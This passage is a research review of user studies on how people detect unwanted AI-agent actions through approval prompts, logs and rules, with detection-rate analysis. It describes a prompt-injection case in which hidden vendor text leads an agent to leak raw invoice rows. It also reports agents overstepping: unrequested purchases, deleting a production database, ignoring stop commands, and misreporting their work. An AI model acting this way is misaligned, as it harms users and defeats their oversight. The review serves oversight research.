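# How well people notice unwanted actions by AI agents: the user studies

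## What it means to notice an unwanted action, and how studies measure it

An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out a task by taking actions in software, such as clicking, sending, buying or editing files. Whereas a chatbot answers questions and leaves the user to act, an agent acts for the user, often over many steps, and the user only sets the task and checks the work. Researchers have begun to measure how well people check this work, especially how often they catch a step that is wrong, goes beyond the request or does harm.

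Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, looked at 21 agent systems deployed as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual operations while the agent works. They defend the practice by arguing that a request like "fix this bug" leaves out most of what the user wants, and that only the user can fill in the rest. That seems right, but a user who knows what they wanted can still fail to notice that the agent is doing something else.

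In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve people Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that operates a web browser. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant into the shopping cart. The agent drafts a plan, which the user can edit, then works through the restaurant's site until the pizza is in the cart, and reports the result. The full sequence of steps is the trajectory. The trace is what the interface shows of the trajectory. It includes the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, a live picture of the browser, and screenshots taken at intervals. People check the trace, which can be wrong. For example, the log of one pizza order miscounted the items in the cart.

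### Errors, overreach and planted instructions

An unwanted action is any step the user would reject if they understood it. The experiments deal with three kinds.

An error is a step that an agent takes toward its assigned task but gets wrong, such as buying museum tickets for the wrong day. To call a step an error, a researcher needs a correct answer to compare it with.

Overreach is an action beyond what the task asked for, whether or not it looks helpful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) divides it into action overreach, such as phoning the airport when nobody requested a call, and data overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Similar cases occur outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents,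 including one in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, to find cheap eggs nearby and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. The paper classifies this as a "boundary violation", a category that covers 261 of the incidents, though incident databases record what people report and are weak evidence of how often such actions happen.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an office example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks permission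 to send report.csv to the auditor. Someone who sees only this request has no reason to object, because the user has approved the auditor, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary.

Yan based the overreach cases on the distinction between an assigned task and extra actions outside it, which comes from AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt-injection attacks. The simulated agent in Yan's study comes up with the extra actions unprompted, whereas an attacker causes them in AgentDojo. The reviewer's job is the same either way, because a request can look identical on the screen whether the agent overreached or an attacker planted the harm.

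Users complain about more than these three things. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 163,487 Reddit posts and identified 23 categories of failure, including agents that misreport what they did and agents that waste time and money without making progress. The study also asked 73 experienced users to rate the failures, and they rated the ones they considered more severe as harder to notice. Because these ratings are opinions and the study did not require anyone to catch a failure, experiments are needed to measure how well people notice them.

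### Before, during and after

A user can oversee an agent before it acts, while it runs, or after it finishes. The 17 experienced software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set controls and planned with the agent in advance, monitored it in real time, and reviewed the finished work.

A user's options depend on when they notice an unwanted action. A user who spots a bad step beforehand can prevent it. A user who notices during the run has to act quickly. In one case from the incident collection of Wang, Zhu and colleagues, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. A user who notices afterwards can only repair the damage, if that is possible.

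Experimenters have also varied what people see. The most minimal format is the confirmation prompt, in which the agent pauses and asks the user to allow or deny the next action. Yan's version described the action plainly and included the data, recipient or amount involved. A live view shows the agent operating the screen. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 experiment on manipulative web design, used a similar format in which participants oversaw a playback of Operator doing a task. A step list, as produced by Magentic-UI, is running text with one entry per action. A log resembles it, but in the version that Hossain and colleagues tested, a separate recorder captures the events, so the agent does not choose the wording. The checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed ticks off the task's requirements and lists the assumptions the agent made. Summaries are shorter still and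 come at the end, as an answer with or without an outline of the process.

### Seeing, understanding, judging, stopping

Asking whether a user noticed an unwanted action involves at least four questions, though many studies score it as one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, lists the conditions for successful oversight: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly, the overseer must then be able to act, and a workable action must exist.

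The invoice case shows how a reviewer can complete one of these steps and still fail at the next. To see the problem, the reviewer needs the line about raw invoice rows on the screen and has to read it. To understand it, the reviewer has to connect that line to report.csv, several steps later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) considers this step too demanding with current interfaces, because the approver has to remember the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions at every decision. To judge the action, the reviewer has to compare the file with the instruction "summary totals only" and decide that the difference matters. To stop it, the reviewer has to refuse in time, and the refusal has to work. One user in the incident collection repeatedly told an agent to stop while it was mass-deleting a Gmail inbox, but the deletions continued.

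Some people stop partway through this sequence. A participant in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, saw that the agent had returned five of the six, and called that "probably good enough". Another noticed that the agent had strayed from the official website and decided to trust it anyway. If a study scored only the final result, both would look like people who had noticed nothing.

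Some experiments measure the stages separately. Hossain and colleagues scored comprehension separately from the decision to approve or deny. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with a coding agent, defines three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully participants think they checked. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to check (reading code, running tests, questioning the agent). Effective oversight is whether they found and dealt with a defect that the researchers had planted. A participant can score well on the first two measures and still fail the third.

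An approval on its own is therefore weak evidence, because the user may have missed the problem or may have seen it and not minded. Yan addresses this by using two standards: whether the task required an action, and whether this participant wanted the agent to do such things automatically, only after asking, or never. The two can conflict in either direction. A participant might want to be asked before the agent books a ride to the airport, even though the booking was part of the task. Many people would also be glad of the unrequested phone call to the airport, which was overreach by definition. Reviewers also disagree about which actions are risky. An approval is even weaker evidence when it takes no act at all, as in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, where participants approved by letting the playback run on.

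So a high approval rate for small unrequested favors probably overstates how much people miss. When the action breaks an explicit instruction from the user, as the raw invoice rows do, it is much less likely that people approved it because they didn't mind.

### Detection rate, false alarms, d′ and c

Refusals are also ambiguous, because a reviewer who denies every action stops all the bad ones without noticing any of them. A single number is therefore not enough to measure noticing, so the better studies report two.

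The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of bad cases that the reviewer flags or refuses. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases that the reviewer flags or refuses. Hossain and colleagues instead report an unsafe approval rate (100% minus the detection rate) and a legitimate approval rate (100% minus the false-alarm rate). Yan reports the share of overreach actions blocked and the share of required actions completed. Both say they report two measures because a design can look protective merely by blocking more of everything.

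Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, turns the two rates into two other quantities that are easier to interpret. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 experiment whose overseers were themselves language models, has a good plain-words account of them. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer; the criterion, c, is where the overseer draws the line between them, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) puts it. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

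$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and about 16% becomes −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer flags good and bad steps equally often, and so does no better than chance at telling them apart. A positive c means the reviewer tends to approve steps, and a negative c means they tend to flag them. The formulas assume, mainly for convenience, that good and bad steps produce impressions with the same bell-shaped spread.

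Suppose a reviewer catches 75% of bad steps and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. Then z(H) is 0.67 and z(F) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.96 and c is about 0.30. This reviewer tells bad steps from good ones fairly well and leans towards approving. A second hypothetical reviewer catches 90% and wrongly flags 25%. Here d′ is again 1.96 but c is −0.30, so the second reviewer is no better at telling bad steps from good ones, only more inclined to flag them. If half the steps are bad, both get 82.5% of their decisions right, so an accuracy score doesn't distinguish them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this criticism, arguing that the usual measures of accuracy and agreement with the AI fail to show whether a design has moved people's threshold for evidence. The difference matters when fixing an interface, because someone who cannot see the problem needs better evidence, and more warnings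 may only add false alarms.

These measures have two practical problems. First, the sign of c depends on what the researcher counts as the signal. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people who accept or reject an AI's advice, a negative c marks someone who tends to accept. Second, having few cases per person makes any individual's d′ rough and can produce a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. This happens when, for example, a participant refuses six bad requests out of six. The usual remedy is to add half a hit to the count and one case to the total, which turns six of six into 6.5 of 7, or 93%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction in testing whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones.

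### Why the share of bad cases matters

How far to trust a reviewer's flag also depends on how common bad steps are, which neither d′ nor c measures. The table applies the first invented reviewer's rates, 75% hits and 10% false alarms, to two sets of 200 steps.

| | 100 bad steps in 200 | 4 bad steps in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad steps caught | 75 | 3 |
| Good steps wrongly flagged | 10 | about 20 |
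| Share of flags that are right | about 88% | about 13% |
| Bad steps among those approved | 25 of 115 | 1 of about 177 |
| Accuracy of someone who approves everything | 50% | 98% |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns, but in the second, about seven in eight flags are mistakes. Each mistaken flag interrupts the user and delays work that was fine. Someone who approved every step in that column without reading would be correct on 98% of them, but would let through all four bad ones.

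Most laboratory studies make unwanted actions common, as in the table's first column. Hossain and colleagues gave each participant six malicious requests and six benign ones. In Yan's study, seven of the 18 actions were overreach. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways to summarize a finished task, using two wrong results for every right one. In each round of *Looks Fine to Me*, two of the three programming tasks contained a defect. Studies use these high rates because rarer unwanted actions would require many more decisions. Hossain and colleagues collected 960 decisions from 80 people, half of them about bad requests. At the 2% rate in the table's second column, only about 19 of those decisions would have involved bad requests, too few to compare four interfaces.

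How often real agents misbehave depends on the agent and the task, so the 2% figure is not an estimate of it. But if bad steps are much rarer in ordinary use than in the laboratory, laboratory figures need to be interpreted carefully for two reasons. As the arithmetic above shows, a flag is less likely to mark a bad step when bad steps are rarer, even if the reviewer's hit rate stays the same. The hit rate probably falls too. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (Montañez, Golob and Xu, 2020), a review of research on phishing and similar tricks, concludes that people are more susceptible to such attacks when the attacks are rarer.

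Expectation also raises detection rates in these studies. A participant whose whole job is to approve or deny requests is more on guard than someone using an agent to order dinner. *Are You Sure?* (2026), an experiment with agents that deceive their users, avoids abstract security puzzles because they would prime people to be suspicious. However, participants in a simulation risk none of their own money or data, and might look harder if they did. On balance, these experiments are more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often everyday users notice unwanted actions, though the size of the error is unknown.

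### Automation bias

A reviewer who sees an agent succeed repeatedly has reason to relax, but relaxing too much is a form of automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that result. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, such as approving an unnecessary payment because the agent presents it as necessary. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag, for example because they never open the cart after the agent's closing message mentions no trouble.

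Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, though people can be aware of this tendency and still over-rely. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds the clause surprising in a regulatory law.

Agents make it harder for people to judge independently. A radiologist using a diagnostic aid can still look at the scan, but a person checking an agent often has mainly the agent's own account to go on. Even someone who reads every line of the trace can therefore fall into overreliance, which means accepting an agent's wrong action or result as right.

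An approval rate alone cannot show that automation bias caused someone to approve an unwanted action, because the same manipulative web page or wrong ticket might have fooled that person working alone. Telling these explanations apart requires a comparison with people who do the task without an agent, which few studies include. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* includes one by having each participant complete eight tasks independently and oversee Operator on eight others.

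## Approving actions one by one: an experiment with a simulated day

Confirmation prompts give the user a chance to stop an unwanted action, but they also interrupt the user. Developers commonly reduce these interruptions by having a second model approve actions that look safe or by letting the user write standing rules in advance. In August 2026, Yan compared both methods with the plain design, in which the user approves every action.

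### A day with a simulated assistant

The results cover 113 adults in the United States. Yan recruited them through the UserTesting platform, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and paid each $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day. It organized the inbox and calendar in the morning, got the user to the airport in the afternoon, and finished the trip plans in the evening.

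The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested. The prompts did not show which actions were necessary, so participants had to work that out.

The 34 people in the approve-everything group clicked Allow or Deny for all 18 actions.

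For the 44 people in the model-screened group, the language model Claude Sonnet 5 had judged each action against the task before the study began. It passed eight required actions and referred the other ten to the user. Those ten were all seven overreach actions and three required actions that spend or delete something: moving a promotional email to the trash, booking the airport ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Participants read in the instructions that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure about.

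The 35 people in the rules group first set a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The assistant followed allow and never rules without a prompt, while an ask rule brought up the same Allow and Deny buttons that the other groups saw. Five actions, such as drafting an itinerary, fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

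### How much overreach went ahead

The rules gave the weakest protection.

| | Approve everything | Model-screened | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | about 40% (97 of 245) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on prompts and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

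Each participant faced seven overreach actions. On average, 2.8 of them went ahead in the approve-everything group, 3.2 in the model-screened group and 4.2 in the rules group. After adjusting for differences between actions and for their order, Yan estimates that the share of overreach actions that went ahead was 20.1 percentage points higher in the rules group than in the approve-everything group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points higher than in the model-screened group (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from the approve-everything group remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

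Yan had preregistered the predictions that the rules would save time overall and bring decisions closer to the preferences people had stated beforehand. The results supported neither prediction. The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but people spent roughly half a minute setting them, and the total time was not reliably shorter. The rules would presumably save time over weeks of use, since people set them only once.

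Participants in the approve-everything group could tell overreach from requested work, but they leaned heavily towards approving. In this group, 94.1% of the required actions went ahead. If refusing a required action counts as a false alarm, the group's hit rate was 59.6% and its false-alarm rate 5.9%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. These figures are rough because they pool 34 people.

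### Which actions people let through

The averages depend a good deal on which actions Yan happened to choose.

| Overreach action | Approve everything | Model-screened | Own rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
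| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Excluding the phone call, which few people would mind, lowers the approval rates to 32% in the approve-everything group, 40% in the model-screened group and 61% in the rules group. The groups stay in the same order, but the participants look somewhat less careless.

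In the approve-everything group, 11 or 12 of the 34 people approved each of five actions, whether it was a $12 insurance policy or the permanent deletion of a work record. This similarity is odd, because people who weighed the consequences would probably be warier of the deletion, or of a machine reading their private messages, than of a small charge. Perhaps about a third of the group allowed almost anything that sounded helpful, but the totals can't confirm this because they don't show whether the same people approved each time.

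### Ten prompts, seven of them overreach

The model-screened group approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than the 40.3% in the approve-everything group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of an improvement. Seven of the model-screened group's ten prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the approve-everything group. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), so the model-screened group should have refused a larger share. Its participants also spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds against 8, although the approve-everything figure includes trivial requests such as looking up the travel time to the airport.

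The model referred every overreach action to the participants, who let almost half of them through. If the system had refused all ten actions that the model referred, it would have blocked every overreach, but the user would also have had no ride to the airport.

It is unclear why the prompts did not work as warnings. They described the actions in the same words as in the other groups, so participants did not learn what had led the model to prompt them. They also could not treat every prompt as a sign of trouble, because three of the ten concerned work they had requested. These three looked much like the overreach. For example, a requested $35 ride resembled an unrequested $25 lounge pass, and a duplicate itinerary resembled an old timesheet.

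### Rules that put off the decision

People in the rules group could have settled many decisions before the day began, but mostly chose not to. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the group's 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

These participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. Allow rules let 15 run automatically, and never rules blocked 31. Participants saw prompts for the other 199, approving 133 and refusing 66. So 148 overreach actions went ahead, nine in ten of them because a person clicked Allow.

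The broad categories may be part of the problem. One rule about money had to cover both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so "never" would have blocked useful work and "allow" would have permitted the overreach. That does not explain the private-information category, where both of the day's actions were overreach and "never" would have blocked no useful work. Even there, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". When prompted, 15 of those 23 let the assistant read their bank transactions and 17 let it read their private messages. They could not have known in advance, though, that no legitimate request of this kind would come up.

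Yan concludes that "ask" looks like a cautious middle option but leaves the decision unresolved. One proposed remedy is to preview the actions that a rule would send back to the user. Another is to have the system suggest narrower rules based on past decisions, such as allowing messages to a recipient whom the user has approved several times. The study did not test either remedy.

Rules would also miss some tools in a real product. The experiment used fixed categories that Yan had checked by hand, but Yan also built a working version in which a language model sorts software tools into categories by reading their descriptions. In a simulation with that version, "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped.

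Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. Yan found no reliable differences between the rules group and the others in control, effort, uncertainty, understanding or willingness to use the interface. These ratings would therefore have given a developer no reason to prefer the design that blocked more overreach.

### Missing it or not minding it

The participants who approved the actions include some who missed the overreach and some who did not mind it. Participants could easily have noticed the overreach and still approved it, because none of the actions broke an explicit instruction from the user and Yan told participants that there were no right or wrong answers.

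Some of the evidence suggests that people missed some of the overreach. Before the day started, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle eight hypothetical situations, several of which closely matched the later overreach. In the rules group, 56 of the overreach prompts were for actions to which the same person had earlier answered "never". People approved 24 of the 56, and 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one.

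The wording may explain part of this. For example, the earlier question about private messages said that the user had not asked the assistant to touch them, while during the simulated day the user had to notice that unaided. In some of the 24 approvals, users probably failed to notice, and in others they probably changed their minds once they had a concrete request and some context. Yan does not claim to know how many were of each kind.

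At the end of the session, participants marked each action that had gone ahead as fine, not what they wanted, or not sure. A tally of these answers would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't give one.

An older security experiment handled this problem better. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, sent people to a games website that appeared to require new software. For some, the installation window listed the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft". The researchers later asked participants to pick the publisher from a list. They counted installers who picked the false name as having made an informed choice, even if it was unwise, and the other installers as uninformed. A similar question after each approval would have made Yan's results much easier to interpret.

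Without it, the approval rates are best taken as upper limits on how often people missed overreach they would have rejected. That limit is about 40% in the approve-everything group, and the true figure could be much lower.

### How solid the comparison is

Random assignment left the rules group small, so Yan recruited more people and put all of them in it, which weakens the randomization behind the finding that this group did worse. To check whether this affected the result, Yan repeated the analysis with the first 94 participants, of whom only 16 were in the rules group. The gap was somewhat larger without the extra recruits, so they did not create it. The rules group blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the approve-everything group (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than the model-screened group (4.4 to 33.5).

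However, the original rules group was oddly small. If participants had an equal chance of landing in each group, about 31 of the first 94 should have been in the rules group, and it would very rarely end up with only 16 by chance. The assignment may have been uneven. But the rules group also had an extra step to complete, and if more of its participants dropped out, those who stayed may have been more easygoing than participants in the other groups and quicker to click Allow.

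Yan points out another weakness in the approval rates at the prompt. Everyone in the approve-everything and model-screened groups saw a prompt for every overreach action. In the rules group, a person with a never rule saw no prompt, so the count leaves out some of the actions people were most likely to refuse. This inflates the group's 66.8% approval rate, though probably not by much. Of all 245 overreach actions in the rules group, including those that ran or stopped automatically, 60.4% went ahead, still about 20 points more than in the approve-everything group.

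People who had just set rules were more permissive, perhaps because setting the rules made them feel protected. The experiment can't test this guess, because the three designs differ in several ways at once.

The paper also has a single author, and no ethics board reviewed the procedure beforehand because Yan had no access to one, though this does not make the numbers wrong. In the study's favor, Yan registered the outcomes, exclusions and types of analysis in advance and released the participant records with identifying details removed. The difference between the approve-everything and rules groups seems likely to be real, but its cause is much less certain. A replication with balanced groups would be worth having before anyone gives up on standing rules.

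### Getting used to the question

Yan's participants spent only two or three minutes on their decisions. People who work with agents every day see many more approval prompts. According to Wang and colleagues, a single request to a coding agent, such as reorganizing a program's login code, can trigger dozens. They argue, largely by analogy with browser warnings, that users become "OK-button machines".

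They mean habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tried to produce an extreme case by paying people to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. At first only the Yes button worked, and a line of text showed how many dialogs the person had answered. Halfway through, without warning, that line changed to an instruction to press No and finish early. Among people who saw an ordinary dialog, 14% pressed No the first time the instruction appeared, and 61% never did. Another group saw the dialog only about 22 times before the change and did no better, with 13% pressing No the first time.

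Twenty-two repetitions is not many more than the 18 prompts in Yan's approve-everything group. But Yan's prompts described a different action each time, whereas the line of text in the dialog gave no useful information until it changed.

Slowing people down helped a lot. When participants had to retype the line before the Yes button would work, nearly three quarters noticed the new instruction at once. With a short delay and a moving highlight leading to the text, 59% did. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concede that these obstacles may have annoyed people into trying the No button. The obstacles also take time on every harmless request, which would matter for an agent that asks dozens of times per task.

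The same pattern appears with people's own phones. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues watched 24 people install an app. At the time, Android showed a list of the app's requested permissions just before installation. Four people looked at the list, ten knew about it but did not look, and ten did not know it existed. Three of the ten who knew but did not look volunteered that they used to read it. One participant had worried about apps that requested her location, until she saw how many did. Part of the problem was that the permissions were hard to understand. In a parallel survey, only 3% of respondents answered three questions about them correctly. Yan's plain descriptions should help with that, but they won't help people who have stopped reading prompts.

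A field experiment by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, comes closest to showing what happens over weeks of approvals. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones, and a warning listed each app's permissions before installation. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and confirmed with a quiz that they knew the four. A student who installed such an app had either missed the permission or disregarded a clear instruction. About 37% of the warnings listed a risky permission, almost the same as the share of Yan's 18 actions that were overreach.

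At the start, the students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end they rejected 64%, even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day. The decline was steeper for students whose warning always looked the same. They finished at 55%, compared with 76% for students whose warning kept changing its appearance. Some of the decline may be reasonable learning, because the apps were in fact safe and nothing bad happened to anyone who installed one.

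The starting rate of 87% is far above the 60% in Yan's approve-everything group. The participants and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap is consistent with the idea that many of Yan's participants approved overreach because nobody had told them it was unwelcome.

Habits also carry over from one kind of dialog to another. *Trained to accept?*, a field experiment with 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, suggests that the more a consent dialog resembles a software license agreement, the more blindly people accept it. *The Fog of Warnings*, an online experiment, found that people who were used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to heed it. If agent prompts work the same way, some users will click through them from the first day.

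But frequent acceptance does not prove habituation. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) randomized the design of cookie banners and found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design didn't push them to, presumably because many of them didn't mind the cookies.

Yan's figures show no sign of habituation during the simulated day. The approve-everything group approved 35% of the overreach in the afternoon and 29% in the evening. The actions differed between the two periods, but each included one unrequested purchase. Of the 34 people, 12 approved the insurance in the afternoon and 11 approved the lounge pass in the evening. So Yan's approval rates come from people who had not yet become habituated to the prompts. If people get used to agent prompts as they do to app warnings, the same people would block less overreach after a few weeks.

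## Approval prompts that show the agent's earlier steps

The prompts in Yan's experiment contained enough information for people to decide whether to approve the action. Someone who read that the assistant wanted to buy a $25 lounge pass, and knew they had not asked for one, could refuse it. Other requests look fine even to a careful reader, because the reason to refuse is something the agent did several steps earlier.

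In the invoice case, for example, the request to send report.csv to the approved auditor doesn't show that the file holds raw invoice rows, although the user had said to send only summary totals. Slowing the user down, which helped so much against habituation, would achieve little here because the user would just spend longer reading a harmless-looking sentence.

### Local and cumulative violations

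Hossain and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule-breaking request. A local violation is evident from the proposed action and its arguments (the details the agent passes to a tool, such as a file and a recipient). An example is sending the totals to a person the user has ruled out. A reviewer can notice a cumulative violation only by connecting the request to earlier events or to the source of a file's contents, as with the raw invoice rows. Printing the recipient in bold would help reviewers notice local violations but not cumulative ones.

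Whether a violation is local depends on the user's instruction as well as the action. If the user had told the agent to send the auditor nothing, the same request to send report.csv would be a local violation, and the recipient's name would be enough to reveal it.

To catch a cumulative violation, a reviewer must know what the user allowed, exactly what the agent is about to do, and how the earlier steps bear on that action. An ordinary prompt only partly describes the pending action. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found that software practitioners judge a request partly by its scope and its fit with the task, but remain unsure what agents do out of view. A full log would contain everything a reviewer needs, but the reviewer would have to work out which lines mattered.

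### An experiment with four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much each of these pieces helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice rounds, everyone approved or denied 12 requests from an agent working with email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Six of the requests were malicious, four involving cumulative violations and two involving local ones. The agent had taken up to 12 steps before each request.

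The short prompt briefly described the action. The detailed prompt added the exact arguments. The log screen added the user's original instruction and a chronological list of everything the agent had done. The last screen, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log screen, arranged differently.

For the invoice case, the ledger shows the user's instruction word for word at the top. Below it are the file's history and a card with the exact transfer awaiting approval. Directly above the buttons, one statement connects the history to the transfer: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the proposed send would transfer it to the approved auditor. The ledger highlights the two events behind that statement, which the reviewer can open to check. It does not label the transfer a violation, because a verdict would have given these participants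 a fact that the people with the log lacked, and the comparison was meant to isolate the effect of the arrangement.

| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Benign requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions right | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
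| Workload rating | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

The unsafe approval rate was about 31 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the short prompt. Adding information accounted for roughly 22 of those points, and rearranging it accounted for eight.

The added information probably had a real effect. With 120 unsafe requests per screen, and treating each decision as independent, a rough 95% interval for the drop between the short prompt and the log is 10 to 35 percentage points. But the log screen added the instruction and the history together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reminding users of their own words may have caused much of the drop. A prompt with the exact arguments and the instruction, but no history, would have been an easy way to test that.

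The first two screens also didn't show the user's instruction, and the paper doesn't say whether participants learned it some other way. If they didn't, they wouldn't have known that the user had asked for "summary totals only", so it isn't surprising that they approved about half of the unsafe requests. In that case, the 55% figure is mostly a measure of what the short prompt leaves out rather than of how attentive people are.

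The comparison between the log and the ledger avoids both problems. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a fall of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8, after adjusting for the task area, the number of steps, the order of the requests and differences between people and scenarios. The ledger probably helped, but the data are compatible with no effect. Reliably detecting an eight-point difference would require around 75 people per screen instead of 20, even ignoring that each person made several decisions.

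Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis, which they describe as exploratory. They also don't say whether they assigned people to the screens at random. With groups this small, a few unusually careful volunteers in the ledger group could account for much of its lead over the log group.

### Better discrimination and more refusals

Benign approvals also fell, from 110 of 120 with the short prompt to 103 with the ledger, so some of the improvement might come from people refusing more actions of every kind. The measures d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias) can separate this effect from better detection.

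| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Detailed prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

As the screens gave more information, people got better at telling unsafe requests from benign ones (d′ rose) and became more willing to refuse (c fell towards zero). These values pool the decisions of everyone who used a screen, without accounting for each of the 20 people making 12 decisions, so they describe the groups only roughly.

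The share of unsafe requests that people refused rose from 45% to 76%, and about two thirds of that rise came from a greater willingness to refuse. If only that willingness had changed, with c falling from 0.75 to 0.19 and d′ staying at the short prompt's 1.26, people would have refused about 67% of the unsafe requests and 21% of the benign ones. If only their ability to tell the two apart had improved, with d′ rising to 1.77 and c staying at 0.75, they would have refused 55% of the unsafe requests and 5% of the benign ones. The better discrimination mainly limited how many benign requests they refused.

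The fall in c is also more certain than the rise in d′. If we treat every decision as independent, a rough 95% interval for the change between the short prompt and the ledger is 0.3 to 0.8 for the fall in c and about zero to 1.1 for the rise in d′. Because d′ rose steadily across all four screens, a real gain is likely, but 80 people are too few to confirm it.

It is unclear why people became more willing to refuse. The log and the ledger showed them the user's restriction with every request, which may have made them watch for breaches. Both also showed more details that could look suspicious in an ordinary request.

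Refusing more often was a good policy in this experiment, where half the requests were malicious. It would be more doubtful if violations were rare. As an illustration, if 20 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people kept the rates they had in the study, they would approve 11 of the unsafe requests and refuse about 82 benign ones with the short prompt. With the ledger, they would approve about five and refuse about 139. Each extra violation stopped would therefore bring roughly nine additional needless refusals. That is well worth it if the violation leaks a company's invoices, but much less so if it adds an unwanted meeting to a calendar.

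### Understanding, confidence and time

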